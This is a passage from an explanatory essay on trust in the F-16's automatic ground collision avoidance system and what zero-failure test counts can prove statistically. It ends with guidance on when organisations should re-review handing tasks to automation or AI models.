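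*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Air Force's research laboratory, found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. Most had distrusted the system at first and ended slightly more cautious than they thought its performance justified. The pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too favourable.

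Researchers then interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots in a field study that was due to last four years, according to Lachance (2015) in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. After the first year, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. Reports that it had saved lives had helped. The researchers were surprised to hear that a recovery did not harm a pilot's reputation. One might have expected colleagues to mock a pilot who was saved, since good pilots were supposed never to need it.

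Opinion therefore seems to have improved once the system was in use, although the earlier interviews were with test pilots and the later ones with pilots from ordinary units, so they don't measure how much any pilot's opinion changed. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), based on a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how they used it, but the survey can't show whether the opinion or the use came first.

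Pilots can also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 test pilots thought Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. Test pilots disagreed about whether the warning marks should appear by default, since a pilot could use them to judge how close to the ground he could go. The first-year field study also found that this display could change how pilots fly on operations. The designers had assumed pilots would fly as they did before. If pilots take more risks, past crash rates become a poor guide to how many lives the system will save.

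Lockheed Martin gives the highest count, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

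### What 1,670 recoveries can prove

By the autumn of 2010, the test team had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, Shapiro reports. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. To find how high it could still be, suppose each recovery fails with probability p, independently of the others. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n successes in a row falls to 5 percent:

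(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,670 recoveries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,670, or about 0.18 percent (one failure in 557 recoveries). The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher than this bound, a perfect run of this length would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.28 percent.

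The recoveries may not have been independent, because an error in the map or a sensor could have made every recovery on the same flight fail. If each flight counts as one trial, the bound is 3/103, or about 2.9 percent. The appropriate bound is probably between this one and the one that counts each recovery as a trial.

Test conditions also differ from service conditions. Test pilots flew at the ground on purpose, in an aircraft that engineers had prepared and were watching closely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the last test flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, which are demanding terrain but only a small part of the world. In service, sensors wear out, maps contain errors, and an unconscious pilot may be slumped against the controls. The developers expected that the system would have prevented at most 98 percent of past crashes, leaving at least 2 percent, about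 eleven times the 0.18 percent bound. The two figures measure different things, probably because the 2 percent includes crashes in which the system would not have detected the danger or could not have recovered in time.

Successful recoveries also don't show how often the system would interrupt a pilot who is in no danger. Measuring that takes hours of ordinary flying, and the same magazine gives a total of 141 flight hours for the tests. Even with no unwanted recoveries in those hours, the upper bound on their rate would be 3/141, or about 2.1 percent per hour. If 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, the tests would still be consistent with as many as 2,500 unwanted recoveries a year, a rate that only experience in the fleet could rule out.

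Auto GCAS is meant to act when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so it would be worth having even if it failed one time in 50, because it would still save nearly everyone who needed it. The standard has to be far stricter for a task in which the machine's own error could cause a catastrophe. To show that such a machine fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. At the rate of the F-16 tests, that would take about 185,000 flights. No realistic trial is possible for a decision to launch nuclear weapons. People who want to automate such a task have to rely on analysis of the design, independent safeguards and hard limits on what the machine can do, and these may not be enough.

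Installing a system in many aircraft provides little evidence from real use if the system rarely acts. Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft in an emergency, for example if the pilot collapses. In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency, which succeeded. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials, but the full equation gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate. Almost all the evidence for Autoland therefore has to come from tests.

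The count of F-16 saves has a similar weakness. It lacks a denominator, which is the problem Mapes found in the old accident data. Calculating the system's failure rate in service would require knowing how many times an equipped aircraft was about to hit the ground, including any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even if the system had never failed, 12 saves alone would give an upper bound of about 22 percent on its failure rate.

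### When to reopen the decision

A new software version should reopen the decision, because trials of the old version count for the new one only where engineers can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. Part of the evidence for Auto GCAS carries over to other aircraft. According to Niedober and colleagues, the 1.5-second limit applies to all of them, but the recovery depends on how each type flies. The F-35, which received the system in 2019, therefore needed its own tests. The Navy's Super Hornet and Growler, which are due to receive the system according to the trade magazine Aviation Week, will need their own tests too. The Air Force said in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) that it is also expanding and upgrading the F-16 version.

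This is harder with AI models because suppliers replace them every few months and their behaviour can change in ways nobody intended. A sensible rule would return the task to parallel running whenever the model changes. This needn't take long, since an organisation can replay thousands of recorded cases in a day, but the replay will include only situations that have already happened.

Conditions can change while the software stays the same. The water utility might start drawing from a different river, or an air defence unit might move to a war with different aircraft. The people who approve the handover should list the conditions it depends on and name someone to check them, because a controller may have no sensor that detects the change.

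Near misses are worth reviewing because they are more common than accidents and organisations can learn from them with less harm. Organisations hear about them only if people are willing to report them, so it matters that F-16 pilots don't lose face after an automatic recovery. The records should also include overrides and times when people switch the system off. A rise in either could reveal a problem with Auto GCAS before there is a crash.

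Loss of skill is easier to miss, since nothing goes wrong until people have to take over. In November 2026, a committee on the safety of private and other non-airline flying warned that declining hand-flying skills and overreliance on autopilots can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Bara expects experienced professionals who review AI output to decline in the same way, catching errors well at first but less well after months without practice. Regular drills and planted errors can reveal the decline. If operators can no longer do the task, returning it to them may be more dangerous than leaving it with a faulty machine, so the organisation needs to retrain them or keep a simpler automatic system in reserve.

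A rule that reserves a task for humans should also be reviewed when the technical reason for it no longer holds. Predator pilots kept landing by hand after automatic landing was available, and F-16 pilots flew without automatic recovery for sixteen years after a version for all flight conditions had flown. Such arrangements can continue without anyone deciding to keep them, so each reserved task should have a written reason, a test result that would remove that reason, and a date for review. If the date passes without a review, the approval requirement should stay in force, since a missed review is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, and someone senior should have to explain the delay.

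When people reserve a task for humans for technical reasons, test results are a suitable basis for reviewing that decision. If they reserve it on principle, the engineers who tested the machine have no special authority to overrule them.
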